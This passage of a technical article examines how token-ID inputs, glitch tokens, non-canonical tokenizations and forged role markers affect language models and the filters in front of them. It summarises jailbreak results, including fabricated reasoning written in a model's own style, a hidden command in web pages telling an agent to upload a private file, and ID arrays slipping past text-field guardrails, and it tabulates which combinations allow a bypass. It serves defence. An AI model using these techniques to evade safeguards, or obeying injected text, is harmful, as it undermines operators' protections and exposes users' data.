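Tang and colleagues give an example of how a glitch token can alter an answer. A model correctly described "fort awesome", with a space, as an icon library. When asked about "fortawesome", which the tokenizer encodes as a single glitch token, it described a game about building forts, so the token had some meaning for the model, but the wrong one.

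Because their repair changes the IDs and not the text, it also tests which of the two causes the trouble. They sampled 2,000 glitch tokens from each of five models and set three kinds of task, with these average accuracies:

| Task | With the glitch token | With replacement IDs |
|---|---|---|
| Answering a question about a named thing | 43.7% | 69.3% |
| Copying text exactly | 39.5% | 65.7% |
| Completing a name in program code | 52.6% | 68.3% |

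Both columns contained the same text, but a non-canonical sequence of well-learned tokens conveyed it better than the canonical sequence did. In a separate test on ten models, the replacements fixed an average of 85.1% of glitch tokens.

Tang and colleagues built those replacements only from pieces that the model already handled well, and tried several combinations for each token before choosing one. In the three models they compared, the chosen replacements fixed 85% to 89% of glitch tokens. Splitting every glitch token into characters or bytes, with the same limit of eight extra tokens, fixed only 32% to 36%. Whether a model handles a respelled word correctly therefore depends considerably on the respelling.

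A token with little meaning can still help an attacker in another way. Tang and colleagues inserted glitch tokens into 1,000 harmful requests per model and had GPT-5.6-Terra judge the answers. The unmodified models responded unsafely to an average of 23.4% of the requests. With the replacement IDs, the average fell to 6.1%. The text didn't change, so the glitch IDs themselves must account for the 17.3-percentage-point difference.

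This result qualifies the argument about learned meaning. The harmful instruction was in ordinary words, whose meanings the model had learned, and the glitch token seems to have interfered with the model's refusal. A padding row might have a similar effect, but the experiment didn't test that. The attack also doesn't depend on an interface that accepts token IDs, because an attacker can type most glitch tokens.

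### Fine-tuning can give a reserved token meaning

An unused row has no learned meaning until someone trains it. Developers can train a reserved entry or padding row already in the table, just as they train a new row added for a control token. Once the ID occurs in the training data, each occurrence contributes to the gradient for its row, and the row can acquire whatever meaning the examples give it.

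Two models with the same tokenizer can respond differently to the same reserved ID. In the original model, the ID may be little more than noise, while in a fine-tuned version it may mark the start of a tool call. The tokenizer file may still list the entry as unused if the developer didn't rename it.

Tang and colleagues warn that their table of replacements applies to only one tokenizer and one set of weights, and that operators must rebuild it after fine-tuning. Rebuilding took between 0.36 and 2.08 hours on eight A100 GPUs for the models they studied. Fine-tuning can also make an operator's list of harmless reserved IDs out of date, even if the tokenizer doesn't change.

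Someone who controls fine-tuning could also teach a model to treat a reserved ID as a command. A caller could then trigger the behaviour by sending that one integer. But the same person could just as well choose an ordinary phrase as the trigger, which would also work through a text-only interface.

### How likely are non-canonical sequences?

Unlike unused rows, the individual tokens in a non-canonical sequence are ones the model has learned, but it has seen the text they spell almost exclusively in its canonical tokenization. *Where is the signal in tokenization space?* (Geh, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) examined how much probability models give to the other tokenizations of a text.

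A language model assigns a probability to a sequence of tokens v₁, v₂, …, vₙ by multiplying the probability of each token given those before it:

P(v) = P(v₁) × P(v₂ | v₁) × … × P(vₙ | v₁, …, vₙ₋₁)

The probability of a text is the sum of P(v) over all token sequences v that spell it. Software normally uses only the canonical sequence, on the assumption that the others contribute almost nothing.

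Models usually give most of a string's probability to its canonical tokenization, the one the tokenizer produces. Geh and colleagues counted 52 ways to spell "Tokens" with Llama 2's vocabulary, and the canonical one received about 99.6% of the probability. But for "tongueless" with a space before it, Gemma gave a slightly higher probability to "tongue" and "less" than to the canonical "tong", "uel" and "ess". When the models generated text freely, the share of fully canonical sequences fell as the text grew longer. Most of the non-canonical sequences were not English, and many contained code.

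Geh and colleagues then tested whether the unlikely spellings carry useful information. For a multiple-choice question, software usually scores each answer by the probability of its canonical sequence. They instead scored each answer by an estimate that also included sampled non-canonical sequences. They tested Llama 2 7B, Gemma 2B and Mamba-130M on 1,000 questions from each of three sets, and used separate questions to choose the number of samples.

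Accuracy rose in eight of the nine combinations. The average gain was 1.49 percentage points for Llama 2, 0.69 for Gemma and 2.23 for Mamba. These gains are small, since one point is ten questions out of 1,000. They appeared before the estimate had settled near the canonical probability, so they came from giving the other spellings more weight than the model did.

This early work has limited relevance to attacks because the questions were canonical and only the answers appeared in other spellings. A model may give a spelling almost no probability as output and still respond correctly when given it as input.

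### How well do models understand them?

*Broken Tokens?* tested that directly by giving three instruction-tuned models (models trained to answer requests) questions from 20 benchmarks in non-canonical form. The models had seen only canonical tokenizations in training. In the random condition, the researchers picked a tokenization at random from all those that split the canonical tokens further. In the character condition, every character was its own token.

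The table gives the average share of its original score that each model kept.

| Model | Random spelling | One token per character |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | 73.1% | 62.0% |

On GSM8K, a set of school-level math problems, Qwen's score fell from 87.3 to 81.2 with random spellings and to 78.8 with single characters. A model that could not understand the questions would have scored close to zero.

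The average shares somewhat overstate how well the weakest model did, because guessing also earns points on multiple-choice tests. On ARC-Challenge, a set of mostly four-option science questions, OLMo fell from 77.0 to 32.4 with one token per character. That is 42% of its original score, but guessing would give about 25 points, or 32%.

The models with higher scores on canonical text were also more robust. Performance generally fell as the researchers split the text into more pieces. An attacker who changes only a few tokens would probably lose less of the meaning than one who splits every word into letters.

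Some tasks became easier. Splitting the text into single characters raised Llama 3.1's accuracy from 66.5% to 73.5% on counting letters, and from 68.6% to 82.9% on choosing the right description of a piece of code. The largest improvement came from grouping digits differently. Llama 3.1's tokenizer splits 1000000 from the left, into 100, 000 and 0. Splitting it from the right gives 1, 000 and 000, the way people group thousands. This raised accuracy on adding and subtracting ten-digit numbers from 36.5% to 70.2%.

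### Why instruction-tuned models cope better

Base models, which have learned only to continue text, responded poorly to single-character input. Their output contained invented spellings such as "haviin" and often made little sense, although parts of it fit the question. Most of the improvement came during the first stage of instruction tuning, in which a model learns from examples of requests and answers.

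*Broken Tokens?* includes a test of whether base models recognise respelled words. When asked to repeat one, the base version of Llama 3.1 succeeded 90.8% of the time and the instruction-tuned version 92.0%.

Another test showed each model two versions of a word. One had a real spelling mistake and canonical tokens, and the other had the right letters but non-canonical tokens. The base model identified the real mistake 48.2% of the time and the tuned model 55.8%, compared with 50% for guessing. Both models apparently treat a non-canonical word much like a misspelled one. A base model continues in the same style and produces more mistakes, while a tuned model has learned to answer fluently however the request looks.

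The boundary between request and answer matters. In another experiment, the researchers trained a small Llama base model on requests and answers, then measured the share of words in its output that appeared in a list of common English words. The share was 0.786 with the normal chat template, but 0.070 when they joined the request and answer without a template. A template with the plain labels "Question" and "Answer" also preserved the ability, so the boundary doesn't have to consist of control tokens.

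This means a respelled instruction submitted as token IDs is most likely to work on a chat model, inside a recognisable turn. On a plain completions endpoint, the caller can supply the turn structure.

### Languages other than English

The benchmarks in that study were in English. Ghosh and Jyothi (2026), in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, repeated the test in 27 languages on six tasks. They respelled the user's entire prompt, including the answer options, but left the system prompt and control tokens unchanged. The table gives the average fall in score, as a percentage of the canonical score.

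| Model | Random spelling | One token per character |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.8% | 41.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 11.4% | 16.1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 9.9% | 20.9% |

Llama's loss with random spellings was about twice the 12.3% that *Broken Tokens?* found for a Llama 3.1 model of the same size in English. The tasks and sampling methods differed, so the comparison is only approximate. Respelling reduced performance more in languages whose canonical text already needs many tokens per word. This may be because tokenizer vocabularies contain more whole words and long pieces for English, which dominates much of the training data.

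Training can also improve this ability. Ghosh and Jyothi found that models fine-tuned on text in several tokenizations handled such input better, and that training on English alone also helped in other languages. This robustness helps ordinary users, but it would also make respelled instructions easier for an attacker to use.

A model that understands a respelled ordinary question might also recognise a respelled harmful request well enough to refuse it. But Ghosh and Jyothi cite a 2025 study by Geh and colleagues in which deliberately chosen non-canonical tokenizations of harmful text bypassed models' safety training. The benchmark studies used random spellings, so they measure how much meaning survives but not how much an attacker can gain by choosing a spelling carefully.

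### Unreachable sequences in automated attacks

Software that searches for jailbreaks often works on token IDs and may generate sequences that no text can produce. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), a toolbox for testing such attacks, includes a stricter filter to remove these sequences. Most hosted chat services accept only text, so an attack on one of them must still work after its text is converted to token IDs.

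Earlier tools applied the decode-and-re-encode test only to the attacker's addition to the prompt. That can miss a merge between the addition and the surrounding text. With the toy tokenizer from earlier, suppose the original prompt is "b" and the attacker adds "c". Their IDs, [1] and [2], each pass the test separately. But the joined text "bc" encodes to [4], so no text produces [1,2]. *AdversariaLLM* avoids this mistake by encoding the whole conversation at once.

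The researchers compared the filters on 3,000 runs of GCG, a method that automatically adjusts the tokens of an attack. The runs produced 750,000 candidate prompts. The older filter rejected 54.7% of them and the new one rejected 56.4%. The difference, which the researchers round to 2%, is about 12,750 candidates. It affected 94% of the runs, and in some cases up to 15% of the candidates that existing filters had accepted were unreachable.

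These numbers cover all candidate prompts, many of which would fail as attacks. A filter rejects a prompt because of its tokens, regardless of what the model would do with it. The 56.4% therefore measures how often this kind of search produces token sequences that text can't, and isn't evidence that such sequences are more dangerous than ordinary text.

A caller with access to an ID interface could submit the rejected candidates, so the interface gives an attacker more prompts to try. Attackers who must use text still have many options, though. *AdversariaLLM* reports that corrections to tokenization, including the new filter, raised measured attack success by up to 28% on some models. That figure combines the effects of several corrections, but it is not evidence that automated attacks need unreachable sequences to succeed.

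### Do models need control tokens to recognise a role?

Control tokens have some of the best-trained embeddings in a chat model, since every training conversation contains them. A forged system or assistant marker should therefore be an effective way to carry an injection. However, *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) shows, by examining models' internals, that other cues also affect which role a model assigns to text.

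They trained probes, which are simple classifiers that take a model's internal activations as input. The training used the same web text placed inside the markers for each of five roles: system, user, the model's own reasoning, its answer to the user, and tool output. Because only the markers differed, a probe could learn only their effect. The trained probe then estimated the probability that each token belonged to a given role.

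Ye and colleagues applied the probes to gpt-oss-20b on a conversation about gardening and changed only the markers. The table gives the probability the probes assigned to a token being the model's reasoning, averaged over the tokens in its reasoning.

| Markers around the text | Probability of "own reasoning" |
|---|---|
| Correct markers | 85% |
| No markers | 83% |
| User markers around the whole conversation | 85% |

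The probe classified reasoning as reasoning even when the markers assigned it to the user. The result was similar for other roles and models. In 200 real conversations tested on four models, the probe assigned user-written text inside tool markers an average user probability of 76% to 88%, and a tool-output probability that never exceeded 20%. An agent encounters user-like text inside tool markers when a web page contains a sentence that sounds like a user's command.

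The probe's estimate of the probability that a token belonged to the system role depended mainly on position. It fell steadily with the token's distance from the start of the prompt, and inserting system markers had no effect. A forged system marker late in a conversation may therefore give an attacker less authority than its ID would lead one to expect. However, the probe measures internal activity, and a marker could still affect the answer in ways that the probe doesn't detect.

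To test behaviour, Ye and colleagues added fabricated reasoning, written in the style of the target model's own, to 313 harmful requests. The attack used only text. Without the added reasoning, the six OpenAI models they tested complied with 0% to 4% of the requests or of standard jailbreaks. The attack succeeded more than 80% of the time on o4-mini and both gpt-oss models, and 17% to 52% of the time on the three GPT-5 models.

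How plausible the arguments in the fabricated reasoning were hardly mattered. The attack succeeded 63% of the time with plausible justifications and 60% with absurd ones, such as a claim that the colour of the user's shirt made the request acceptable. Style mattered far more. When another model removed the target's characteristic phrasing from the reasoning but kept the argument, success fell from 61% to 10%, the drop mentioned earlier.

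Both versions were inside the same user markers, so control tokens can't explain the fall. The rewriting might have made the text less persuasive in some other way, but that is unlikely to be the explanation, because making the arguments absurd had only a small effect. The probes' average probability of "own reasoning" for the fabricated text also fell from 79% to 29% after the rewriting, which suggests that style was the cause.

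A similar pattern appeared in attacks on agents. Ye and colleagues hid a fixed command to upload a private file in web pages and varied only the text around it. Some versions included an explicit statement that the command came from the user. Over 1,000 attempts, the attack succeeded 2% of the time in the group where the probe gave the command the lowest probability of being user text, and 70% of the time in the group with the highest.

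The probe experiments covered four models with 20 to 120 billion parameters, and larger models may separate roles better. All the successful attacks used text, so they don't measure how much an attacker would gain from adding real control-token IDs.

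## Would a text filter miss such input?

A forged role marker or a respelled request helps an attacker only if it gets past the operator's filter. When a prompt arrives as token IDs, the result depends on what the operator's software passes to that filter. There are four main arrangements:

- A text-field filter reads only the parts of a request that contain text, so it never receives an ID array.
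- A decoding filter reads the text that a decoder produces from the IDs, for example with a list of banned words.
- A re-encoding classifier is a model that takes the decoded text and encodes it again with its own tokenizer.
- A shared-ID classifier is a model that reads the same IDs as the protected model.

The toy tokenizer from earlier, with merge skipping and control-token parsing off, shows how they differ. Suppose the operator wants to block the text "abc", and the re-encoding classifier's tokenizer gives the letters a, b and c the IDs 10, 11 and 12. The toy has no byte tokens, so the last row uses the cl100k token for E0 A4, the first two bytes of the Hindi letter अ.

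| IDs sent to the model | Text-field filter receives | Decoding filter receives | Re-encoding classifier receives | Shared-ID classifier receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [3,2], canonical | nothing | "abc" | [10,11,12] | [3,2] |
| [0,1,2], non-canonical | nothing | "abc" | [10,11,12] | [0,1,2] |
| [5], unreachable entry | nothing | "abc" | [10,11,12] | [5] |
| [6], control token | nothing | nothing, or "cc" | nothing, or [12,12] | [6] |
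| [7], padding row | nothing | nothing, a substitute symbol or an error | depends on the decoder | [7] |
| [3,7,2], padding row inside a word | nothing | "abc" if the decoder drops 7 | [10,11,12] if the decoder drops 7 | [3,7,2] |
| [8] or [−1], out of range | nothing | depends on the decoder | depends on the decoder | an ID with no row |
| half of अ | nothing | the replacement character | its ID for that character | the original ID |

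The text-field filter receives nothing in any row, including the first, which contains the canonical sequence for the banned text. A caller who can send an array past such a filter can therefore use the IDs of the ordinary words and doesn't need unreachable ones.

The decoding filter and the re-encoding classifier both receive "abc" in each of the first three rows, so they treat the three sequences the same way. In the row for [3,7,2], a decoder that drops the padding ID joins the two halves of the word, and a word list would match the joined word. A decoder that puts a symbol in the gap would produce something like "ab?c", which a simple word list would miss.

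### When the filter gets only text fields

LiteLLM, a gateway that passes requests from applications to models run by many companies, lets operators attach filters called guardrails. LiteLLM's *[BETA] Generic Guardrail API* describes how the gateway extracts text and images from a request and sends them to an outside filter, which can block, allow or rewrite them. The format has fields for strings, images, tool definitions, tool calls, chat messages and information about the caller. It has no field for token IDs, although the interface supports the completions endpoint, and OpenAI's original format for that endpoint accepted prompts as arrays of IDs.

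LiteLLM's *Adding Guardrail Support to Endpoints* gives sample code for the extraction step. The code goes through the messages, collects every string, and calls the filter only if it has found at least one. If a message contained only a list of integers, the code would find no strings and return the request unchecked.

A chat endpoint would normally reject such a message anyway. But a developer who adapted the sample for a prompt field that accepts integers would have to add a case for them. The sample is a template, and LiteLLM's own code for completions may handle arrays differently, so this isn't evidence that anyone can bypass the product.

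LiteLLM's *Lakera AI* lists the request fields that a test on version 1.110.3 verified are covered by a filter from Lakera, a security company. For embeddings requests, which turn text into vectors, the verified inputs are a string or a list of strings. The completions endpoint isn't listed, so its coverage is unverified, though the filter may still cover it.

The same test had an unexpected result with ordinary text. The gateway sends a request's "instructions" field to Lakera, yet a request with flagged text only in that field still reached the model provider. An operator therefore has to check both that the filter receives a field and that it blocks requests with flagged text there.

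Operators can also write their own filter. According to LiteLLM's *Custom Guardrail*, such a filter gets the request body along with the extracted text, so it could inspect the prompt field and detect an array. Most guardrails, however, use only the extracted text.

An ID array might also get through by causing an error at the filter. By default, LiteLLM blocks a request if an outside filter fails, for instance by returning an answer that the gateway can't parse. But an operator can choose to let such requests proceed without a verdict, which the documentation calls "a complete bypass on failure".

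### What decoding leaves out

An operator can decode ID arrays before filtering them, but decoding functions are usually meant for a model's output. Hugging Face describes the decode function in its tokenizers library as a way to decode "anything coming back from a Language Model", and the function removes special tokens by default. This keeps the end marker out of an answer shown to readers, but in an input filter it also removes special tokens that an attacker may have forged, so the filter never checks them.

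How much evidence of a forged turn remains in the decoded text depends on the chat format. In harmony, the role's name is an ordinary word that follows a marker, so a forged system turn still leaves the word "system", run together with the neighbouring text. In Phi-3, a single control token opens the assistant's turn, and removing it leaves no sign of a forged change of speaker.

The operator can set the decoder to keep control tokens, but the text is then ambiguous. In the toy, the control token [6] and the ordinary letters [2,2] both decode to "cc", so a filter can't distinguish the marker from the two letters. A marker doesn't prove bad intent either, because legitimate callers of a plain completions endpoint have to include turn markers to get good answers from a chat model.

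The IDs of padding rows may not show up in the decoded text at all. When a program looks up a single ID outside the vocabulary, Hugging Face's library returns None, Python's value for "no value". The documentation doesn't specify what the decode function does with such an ID in the middle of a sequence. It could drop the ID, insert a symbol or report an error, so an operator would have to test it.

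Broken bytes usually become the replacement character, U+FFFD, which often appears on screen as a question mark in a diamond. This character is a sign that something was invalid, but the filter can't recover the original bytes from it. Ordinary text can also contain U+FFFD, for example when someone copies from a badly converted document, so a filter that blocked every prompt containing it would block some harmless ones.

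*Adversarial Tokenization* (Geh, Shao and Van den Broeck, 2025) reports 8,381 pairs of tokens that decode to the same string in Gemma 2, 121,995 in OLMo 2 and 309,862 in Llama 3. Most of the Llama 3 pairs may come from tokens that hold only part of a character and decode to a replacement character. A group of n tokens that all decode to the same string forms n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 787 tokens that each decode to one replacement character would account for 309,291 pairs. The Llama 3 total can therefore exceed the size of the vocabulary even if most words have no duplicate.

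### Decoding in NVIDIA Dynamo

NVIDIA's Dynamo, software for serving language models, includes a tokenizer for the Kimi models. Its decoder, in version 1.1.1, works as follows:

1. If the calling program has asked it to skip special tokens, it deletes every ID on its list of special tokens.
2. It converts the remaining IDs to bytes and tries to read them as UTF-8.
3. If the bytes are valid, it returns the text and labels it complete.
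4. If they are not, it replaces the invalid parts with U+FFFD. It labels the result partial if the text ends with that character.

One of NVIDIA's tests puts a start token before "hello" and an end token after it, then decodes the sequence with skipping on. The result is only "hello". A filter that received this text couldn't tell whether the sequence had contained the two control tokens.

Other tests use a Chinese character made of three byte tokens. The first one or two tokens give a partial result, and all three give the character. When an answer arrives one token at a time, the software waits for the missing bytes before it displays anything. An earlier version raised an error on an incomplete character. That would have alerted a filter, but the new behaviour is better for users reading an answer.

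The partial label is not a reliable warning for an input filter. It depends on whether the text ends in U+FFFD, so invalid bytes followed by an ordinary word should produce text labelled complete, even though the replacement character would still be in it. A vocabulary entry that really stands for U+FFFD also decodes as complete, correctly, because its bytes are valid.

Kimi's format reserves 256 IDs directly above the ordinary vocabulary, and the model's configuration file names some of them. Dynamo invents names for the rest and counts them all as special, so they disappear when skipping is on. Its encoder always parses control tokens, so typing one of the invented names produces the reserved ID, even though that ID has no assigned purpose.

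A bug shows how easily that can change. The number in the made-up name should be the token's ID, but an earlier version counted from the start of the reserved block. In NVIDIA's test tokenizer, ID 258 therefore had a name containing the number 2. The encoder didn't recognise the correct name for 258 and split it into ordinary tokens. A benchmark prompt full of such names grew from 8,192 tokens to 9,038, and TensorRT-LLM rejected it. An operator who filtered text for the spellings of reserved tokens would have needed a different list after the fix.

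None of this code is an input filter. It shows what an input filter would inherit if an operator built one on this decoder.

### Same words, different response

Decoding works best on non-canonical sequences, because it loses none of their words. Let g be a filter's verdict on a text and f a model's response to a token sequence. If σ₁ and σ₂ decode to the same text, then

g(dec(σ₁)) = g(dec(σ₂))

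for any filter that always gives the same verdict on the same text. A model has no such guarantee. Ghosh and Jyothi call a model invariant to tokenization if f(σ₁) ≈ f(σ₂), and all three of the models they tested fell short of this.

A word list that blocks "abc" in the decoded text blocks it however it is split into tokens. The risk lies in requests that the filter lets through. Many operators rely on the model to refuse some harmful requests, and a filter may pass a borderline prompt that the model would refuse in its canonical form. If splitting the prompt into different tokens weakens the refusal, the filter won't help, even though it checks the correct text.

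The difference in response usually doesn't help the attacker, because the model just interprets the text a little less accurately. Ghosh and Jyothi analysed English science questions with a logistic regression, which estimates how various factors change the odds of an outcome. The odds of a correct answer to the respelled version were about 31 times higher if the model had answered the canonical version correctly than if it hadn't (a coefficient of 3.42). Questions with more tokens per word in canonical form were more likely to be answered incorrectly.

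Non-canonical token sequences may disrupt a model's refusals more than its understanding. Geh and colleagues found in 2025 that such sequences can weaken both a model's safety training and safety classifiers that read the same IDs.

A filter on the model's answer is better placed to catch harmful content than a filter on the prompt. The answer is ordinary text by the time the filter reads it, so harmful content would be visible even if the prompt had passed. In the tests in *Broken Tokens?*, instruction-tuned models also consistently replied with canonical tokens, even when the prompt was split into non-canonical ones.

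### Classifiers that read the same IDs

A classifier that reads the same token IDs as the protected model loses nothing in decoding, since it receives the control tokens, padding rows and partial characters that a decoder might drop. It needs the same tokenizer as the protected model, or the IDs would stand for unrelated words. Geh and colleagues note that Meta's classifier Llama Guard shares its tokenizer with Llama 3, and Google's ShieldGemma with Gemma 2, so these pairs could work this way.

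A classifier that receives an ID may not have learned what it means. The classifier has its own embedding table, whose padding rows are probably as untrained as the protected model's. If a developer later fine-tuned the chat model to give a reserved ID a meaning, the classifier wouldn't have learned that meaning. A forged marker could also confuse the classifier if the classifier uses the same control tokens to separate the prompt under review from its own instructions.

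Non-canonical sequences are a more practical concern, because safety classifiers are language models that normally see canonical text in training. BoolQ, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions about short passages, is fairly close to a classifier's task, so it gives some idea of how well such a model handles non-canonical input. In *Broken Tokens?*, random tokenization lowered Llama 3.1's BoolQ score from 86.2 to 67.0, but Qwen 2.5's only from 84.8 to 79.8.

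The study also found that models kept more of their performance when they wrote a short answer than when they picked an option, with averages of 90.3% and 85.6% for Llama 3.1. The suggested explanation is that a model writing an answer gradually builds up correctly tokenized text that it can use as context. A classifier that gives its verdict in a single token has no such context, so respelling might affect it more than it affects the chat model it protects.

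The multilingual results show the opposite pattern. When Ghosh and Jyothi's figures are averaged by type of task, Qwen3-8B's score fell with random spellings by about 16% on short answers and 9% on multiple-choice questions. The other two models they tested also lost more on short answers. These benchmarks therefore don't establish whether a classifier is generally more fragile than a chat model, and none of them measured detection of harmful requests.

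A re-encoding classifier avoids the problem because it turns the decoded text into its own canonical sequence. Meta's *Moderations* describes a service based on Llama Guard that may be an example. It takes a list of messages and presumably encodes their text itself, so an application with a prompt in token IDs would have to decode it first. The classifier could then process the words in their usual tokenization, but it would still miss anything the decoder had dropped.

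The filter's settings can also cause an error if the decoder keeps control tokens and the classifier's tokenizer parses their spellings. A harmless prompt that quotes a marker would then give the classifier a real control token, although the protected model received the marker as ordinary text. Dynamo's encoder would have this effect because it always parses these spellings.

### Which combinations allow a bypass

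A bypass has two requirements. First, the filter must either pass a prompt that it would have blocked as text or miss a token that changes how the model treats the prompt. Second, the model must respond in a way that helps the attacker, which rules out many of the stranger inputs.

| Attacker can send | Filter | Kind of input | Is a bypass possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| text | any | unreachable IDs | no, because the tokenizer never emits them |
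| text | before the tokenizer | typed control tokens, with parsing on | yes, if the filter ignores their spellings |
| ID arrays | text-field | ordinary words | yes, without any unusual IDs |
| ID arrays | decoding or re-encoding | control tokens | yes, for a forged role that the decoder drops |
| ID arrays | decoding or re-encoding | non-canonical sequences | the filter gets the words, but the model may refuse less often |
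| ID arrays | shared-ID | non-canonical sequences | yes, if the classifier misjudges them |
| ID arrays | any | padding rows | the filter may miss them, but they carry little or no instruction |
| ID arrays | any | out-of-range IDs | unlikely, because the main risk is a crash |

The clearest way to bypass a filter that checks only text fields is to send an array of token IDs. This works only if the engine behind the filter accepts such arrays and the attacker can reach that interface. An attacker who controls a component after the filter could similarly insert token IDs there.

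Control tokens are the most likely to get past a filter that decodes token IDs to text, because they are well trained and common decoders drop them by default. But the probe experiments on role confusion suggest that a forged marker may give an attacker less authority than its ID implies. The attacker's actual instruction would also still be in the decoded text, so a filter that judges it harmful would block it with or without the marker.

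Padding rows and unreachable vocabulary entries are less likely to carry an injection past the filter. An unreachable entry decodes to its spelling, so the filter receives the word. A padding row might disrupt a model's refusals, as glitch tokens can, but the filter could still read the request around it.

A limited search for reports about ID arrays and guardrails found no public case of someone using never-emitted IDs to get past a text filter. No query specifically targeted padding rows, reserved entries or glitch tokens, so the search could have missed a case described in those terms. The nearest published results involve other kinds of input. Geh and colleagues studied unusual sequences of ordinary tokens, and Ding and Xu crashed serving engines by typing the spellings of placeholder tokens. The lack of reports is also only weak evidence that such an attack would fail, because ordinary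 IDs would already get past a text-field filter and an attacker would have no reason to try never-emitted ones.

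## What should a serving stack check, and what does each check miss?

An operator can stop most callers from sending token IDs, but some trusted programs need to send them, and anyone can type out a control token as text. A serving stack therefore needs several checks. The table lists them in the order they apply to a request.

| Check | What it stops | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse IDs from untrusted callers | almost all input that no text produces | injections in ordinary words, typed control tokens |
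| Test both bounds | out-of-range IDs | padding rows, control tokens, non-canonical sequences |
| Allow only listed IDs | padding rows, unreachable entries, unassigned reserved tokens | unusual sequences of listed IDs |
| Accept control tokens only from the server's template | forged turn markers | ordinary text that imitates another role |
| Match placeholders to attached media | crashes caused by a placeholder with no image or video | instructions written inside an image |
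| Round-trip check, where the operator wants one | non-canonical sequences, invalid bytes | any canonical sequence |
| Filter the exact input the model will read | requests that the filter recognises as harmful | requests that the filter misjudges |
| Check IDs again inside the engine | invalid IDs that the engine creates itself | valid IDs, whatever they mean |

### Refusing IDs at the entrance

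The simplest check is on the prompt's data type. A gateway in front of the model accepts string prompts and rejects any that contain integers, including integers in nested arrays. This stops callers from choosing a padding row or respelling a word.

The gateway has to check the prompt embeddings field as well as the prompt field, because vLLM's schema for completions requests accepts a request if either has content. A gateway that checked only the prompt would miss a request made entirely of vectors. Prompt embeddings are off by default, but the schema treats an array of token IDs as a normal kind of prompt, so an operator who wants to refuse arrays should do so before the request reaches vLLM.

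In some stacks, the engine can't make this distinction because it never receives text. According to a comment in a Rust code library on Docs.rs, TensorRT-LLM relies on its client to apply the prompt template and the tokenizer. The client should be the operator's own software. It has to reject token IDs from outside, and the network has to block outsiders from contacting the engine directly.

Training software still needs an ID interface, so the remaining checks matter most for operators who provide one. Some also protect text-only services.

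### How vLLM tests the range

A complete bounds test accepts a token ID x only if 0 ≤ x < V. The function in vLLM that prepares a prompt for the engine does less. It finds the largest ID in the prompt and refuses the prompt if

largest ID > max(highest ID in the tokenizer, V − 1)

An older version of vLLM compared the largest ID only with the tokenizer's highest ID. For the toy tokenizer from earlier, the highest ID is 6 and the model has eight rows, so the older limit is 6 and the newer one is 7.

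| Prompt | Largest ID | Older test | Newer test |
|---|---|---|---|
| [3,2], ordinary text | 3 | accepts | accepts |
| [7], padding row | 7 | refuses | accepts |
| [8], no row | 8 | refuses | refuses |
| [−1], no row | −1 | accepts | accepts |
| [3,−1] | 3 | accepts | accepts |

The newer test lets the IDs of padding rows through. According to a comment in the code, Qwen3 models have IDs that their tokenizer lacks, while some models that accept images have placeholder IDs in the tokenizer that the language model lacks. vLLM uses the larger of the two limits to cover both cases.

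A strict limit can reject legitimate requests. vLLM rejected valid image IDs for Qwen-VL-Chat, an older model that accepts images, because the IDs were above the limit it applied. A model can also, in principle, generate the ID of a padding row, since it usually scores every row when it picks the next token. A client that included this output in its next prompt would get an error for a token the model had generated.

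The higher limit can also admit IDs that neither the tokenizer nor the model has. Suppose the toy tokenizer had an image placeholder with ID 9, while the model still had eight rows. The limit would rise to 9, so ID 8 would also pass. The placeholder may not need a row, because the engine replaces it with image vectors, but nothing would replace ID 8. An operator could avoid this by listing the valid placeholders individually instead of raising the limit for every ID.

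### Where the lower bound comes from

The function checks whether IDs are too large but sets no lower bound, so it doesn't catch negative ones. Other parts of vLLM set a lower bound for requests that arrive over the network. The current completions schema requires every ID in a prompt to be at least 0. The token-generation endpoint has its own validator that looks for negative IDs, presumably to refuse the request if it finds any.

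Earlier versions of vLLM's completions and token-generation schemas lacked these tests and accepted any list of integers, so an older installation may have no lower bound on token IDs at either endpoint. The schemas also apply only to requests that come through those endpoints, so a Python program that runs vLLM directly should test for negative IDs itself.

vLLM skips its upper-bound test if no tokenizer is loaded, which is a supported configuration set with skip_tokenizer_init. According to a copy of vLLM's documentation, the engine then expects "valid prompt_token_ids" from the caller. Operators are likely to choose this setting when another program does the tokenizing, which would leave the test out of the stacks that rely most on ID input.

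A bounds test doesn't need a tokenizer, because V is in the model's configuration. The older vLLM code already checked the IDs in the logit_bias setting against both bounds, using only V. The same code skipped its check of another output setting when there was no tokenizer, with a comment that the model would handle invalid tokens. As the earlier examples showed, an invalid token may cause a crash or produce a vector of zeros.

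### A list of permitted IDs

A complete bounds test still accepts the ID of every row in the embedding table. An allowlist accepts only the IDs a particular caller may use. For most callers, these are the IDs the tokenizer emits for ordinary text. The list leaves out padding rows, unassigned reserved entries, and entries the tokenizer never produces.

The check needs only one lookup per token and about 19 kilobytes for a list with one bit for each of Qwen3's 151,936 IDs. Building the list correctly is harder. It has to match the tokenizer's settings, such as merge skipping, or it could block ordinary text. The operator also has to rebuild it after changing the tokenizer, or after fine-tuning gives a reserved ID a meaning.

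The same list should cover settings that influence the output. vLLM's completions schema includes logit_bias and allowed_token_ids, the latter of which restricts the model to the IDs a caller names. A caller could use either to force an ID into the model's context after the prompt checks have run.

An allowlist doesn't check the order of tokens. In the toy example, IDs 0, 1 and 2 must all be on the list because people type single letters, so the non-canonical sequence [0,1,2] passes.

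### Control tokens and placeholders

The server should accept or refuse a control token based on who supplied it. It should encode user text with control-token parsing off, then insert the template's markers as IDs. If a trusted caller submits message content as IDs, the server should refuse any control ID in it. A caller who writes a whole prompt for the completions endpoint has to include turn markers, so the operator can either trust that caller to place them correctly or require the chat endpoint.

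The rule keeps the markers genuine, but user text can still resemble text from another role and cause the role confusion described earlier. *MetaBreak* (2025) found that removing control tokens from user input is not enough to prevent jailbreaks.

Image and video placeholders need the same rule. For example, Qwen-VL's original tokenizer can add image tokens itself, so vLLM removes that ability and lets only the server's image-processing code insert them. The server should also check that placeholders match images and videos one to one, because a placeholder with no media could crash vLLM, as in CVE-2026-44222.

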